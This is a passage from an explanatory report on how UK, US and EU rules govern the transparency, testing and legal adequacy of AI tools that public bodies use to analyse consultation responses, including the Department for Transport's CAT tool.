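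A more basic limitation is that the standard calls for one record per tool, but reliability varies from one consultation to the next. Someone who responded to the Water Commission can't learn from Consult's record how officials changed the themes or how many responses they checked. According to the record, each department is also responsible for its own data protection assessment.

Public bodies can tell respondents more directly that AI may analyse their answers. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's public transport, posted a notice saying this on its consultation website, where people can read it before they respond. TfL's *AI Public Disclosure Statement* explains that software first removes names and contact details, and that trials of AI-assisted thematic analysis could use people's anonymised answers from March 2026.

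### Has the CAT's record appeared?

The CAT was already in use when the Department for Transport published its evaluation in December 2025. The department said then that it had drafted a transparency record for the tool and would publish it. It is unclear whether it has done so. The government's online index, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed the department in mid-2026, but possibly for another tool's record.

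The delay matters less than it would for a tool with no published evaluation, because the department's report contains far more evidence than a typical record. But few people will know to look for a technical report, and the index is meant to let anyone find out which tools a department uses.

### The American memorandum

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 on their use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" uses. OMB counts a use as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or safety. A use can qualify even if a person makes the final decision.

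OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including the detection of fraud in government services. A US version of DWP's model for benefit advances would probably fall into this category. A tool that only sorts comments on a proposed rule is probably not high-impact, because the agency bases its decision on the arguments in the comments and the sorting does not change anyone's rights.

The answer might be different if the tool filtered out comments before officials saw them. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT to judge whether humanities grants were related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to answer in under 120 characters. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warns in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that officials could just as easily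 tell an AI to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes hiding protected speech, but it is unclear whether this covers comments sent to an agency.

For high-impact uses, an agency must test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. If it can't inspect a supplier's model, it can send the model test questions and study the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor performance, train the staff who use the tool, and, when appropriate, give people a way to appeal.

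Agencies must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after explaining why in writing. OMB sets no minimum test score or sample size. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses and a summary of any waivers, but the minimum practices do not require them to publish test results.

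A tool for sorting comments may barely appear in the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires individual entries for high-impact uses. Agencies can publish a general list of routine uses, and the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* puts document summarisation in this group. An agency might classify comment summarisation the same way.

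Some groups have sued for records that would show whether and how agencies use AI in rulemaking, as in Student Defense's *Complaint* (2025). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse comments, according to a news report summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

### The European AI Act

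The main duties in the European Union's AI Act also apply only to a list of "high-risk" uses. For public bodies, these include assessing whether people qualify for benefits, and many uses in policing, migration, education and the courts. A European system like DWP's would probably be on the list if it helped decide who received a benefit. France's search for swimming pools probably isn't, because the list doesn't cover ordinary tax administration.

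It does not cover consultation analysis either. Its category for democratic processes is for systems meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use one must generally assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

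The table applies the three sets of rules to a tool that only sorts consultation responses.

| Rules | Do the main duties apply? | Tests the rules require | What the public body must publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK transparency standard | Yes, for central government | None | A record describing the tool |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Probably not | None of the high-impact tests | An inventory entry, possibly a general one |
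| EU AI Act | No | None of the high-risk tests | No entry in the high-risk database |

### Does a machine's reading count?

English courts judge consultations by four principles from a 1985 case about school closures. The principles, which the UK Supreme Court endorsed in 2014, require a public body to consult while its plans can still change, give people enough information to respond, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their responses into account.

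Ministers have never had to read every response. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that a minister can rely on a summary by officials. But it held that the minister is not treated as knowing what only the officials know. If a summary leaves out something the minister was legally bound to consider, the decision may be unlawful. This is probably true whether a person or a machine made the omission.

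US law is more specific about the result. *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, explains that an agency making a rule must publish a proposal, take comments, consider them and respond to the significant ones. A comment can be significant even if only one person makes the point.

This is a harder test for an AI tool than counting common themes. Suppose 30 people each raise a different significant point, and the tool overlooks 10% of such points. It will miss three on average, and has about a 4% chance of catching all 30. Three missed comments would not change a ranking of themes in 50,000 responses, but any one of them could give someone grounds to challenge the rule. The CAT's list of "golden insights" addresses this problem, but the evaluation's main scores do not show how many such points it misses.

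Neither British nor American courts appear to have decided whether reading by AI satisfies these duties. DSIT says in Consult's record that it is working through the question with government lawyers. Delegating the reading is not new. According to GovExec, Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories.

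In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida argues that AI could satisfy the US procedure on paper while defeating its purpose. An agency might use AI to draft a proposal, analyse the comments and write the replies, with an official approving each draft. The replies could be more detailed than usual even if nobody had read the best comments in full. An employee who has to write a rebuttal may come to doubt the agency's position, whereas a model told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" will probably do so. Aida wants agencies to disclose when they use AI for this work, and perhaps which models and instructions they use.

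Agencies often settle on a rule before they see any comments, so their staff may not engage deeply with the comments either. Another article in Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog that published Aida's, argues that courts will judge a rule by its reasoning, so a rule will fail if the agency ignores important evidence or objections, whether or not AI helped to write it. A third article on the blog, from the group Governing for Impact, responds that the law can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement.

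If AI groups the comments and officials then read and answer the main arguments, people still consider the comments. The legal risk is greater if AI also decides which comments are significant and writes the replies. US agencies usually post comments online, so someone whose argument went unanswered can show the comment to a court. British departments often publish only a summary, which makes an omission harder for outsiders to discover.

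### Testing again when the model changes

The CAT's developers found that small changes to their instructions affected the results. When they upgraded the models, they had to rewrite the instructions and repeat the evaluation. A published score therefore applies only to the combination of model and instructions that was tested. A newer model may be better at most tasks and still do worse with instructions written for the old one.

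Retesting takes fairly little work because a department can reuse its human labels. Suppose people have decided whether each of 500 responses mentions a theme, and the old model matches their labels on 430. The new model matches on 410. It gets 30 responses wrong that the old model got right, and ten right that the old model got wrong. Its accuracy has fallen by four percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the fall is probably real. If the department had tested the new model on a different 500 responses, the margin would have been about 4.5 points, too wide to tell whether the new model was less accurate.

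The Department for Transport also fixed the settings that control randomness in the models' answers, so it could distinguish the effect of an upgrade from chance variation.

If the same labels are reused to test the tool after every change, developers may tailor the tool to them. In its advice on buying AI, OMB tells agencies to check for this problem and to make sure that suppliers do not train their systems on the test data.

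If a department changes models during a consultation, one version may label the first 20,000 responses and another the rest. A theme may then seem to become more common only because the new version assigns it more readily. The department should run the final version on every response.

The rules contain little about retesting consultation tools. OMB requires agencies to reassess high-impact AI after a "significant modification", which includes an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The British guidance only recommends keeping the record up to date. A record would be more useful if it included the exact model version, the date of the last test, and the score for the version now in use.

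### What have auditors and other outsiders found?

In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised slow progress on the transparency standard, under which public bodies had published only 33 records by that January. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136 records from 73 public bodies. Without a list of all the tools that need records, nobody can calculate what share have one. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) set out plans to finish publishing the relevant records within a year and to assess whether they were achieving their purpose.

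US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply OMB's minimum practices to high-impact AI. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required details for 90 deployed uses and withdrew four others. The Department of Homeland Security missed the deadline and posted its update in July, FedScoop later reported.

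Agencies can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a use is not high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Agencies declared 445 uses high-impact in the 2025 inventory, according to GovExec (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts another 110 in a category OMB presumes to be high-impact, which agencies decided were not. Many of those decisions may be right, since an office assistant rarely determines anyone's rights, but each was made by the agency that would otherwise have had to do the extra work.

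The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that OMB's guidance did not fully address the privacy risks of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO told agencies to collect the lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

These reviews mostly examine whether agencies have followed procedures, and none measures how accurately a tool sorts responses. The public depends on the people who built the tools to evaluate their accuracy.

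### Who should run the tests?

Developers know where a tool is likely to fail. The Department for Transport published some unflattering results about the CAT, including low precision in blind theme generation. But developers also choose the tests and which results to emphasise, and they have a reason to want the tool to succeed. The department, for example, estimates that the CAT could save it £1.5 million to £4 million a year.

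Official rules allow a good deal of self-assessment. The independent reviewer that OMB requires works for the agency using the tool and reviews its impact assessment, but has no duty to repeat the tests. Under the EU's AI Act, the developers of most listed high-risk systems can certify their own compliance.

An independent evaluator would choose the material, have people label it blind, and run the version of the tool that officials use. Two trained researchers could each label 500 responses to one question in about ten hours of work between them. The Department for Transport estimates that a medium-sized consultation costs £80,000 to £100,000 and that the CAT saves 50% to 70% of this, or £40,000 to £70,000. The department could pay for an independent test of several questions and still keep most of the saving.

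Publishing the full evaluation also lets readers check what others say about it. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported that the CAT was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. The department's published evaluation found no evidence of this.
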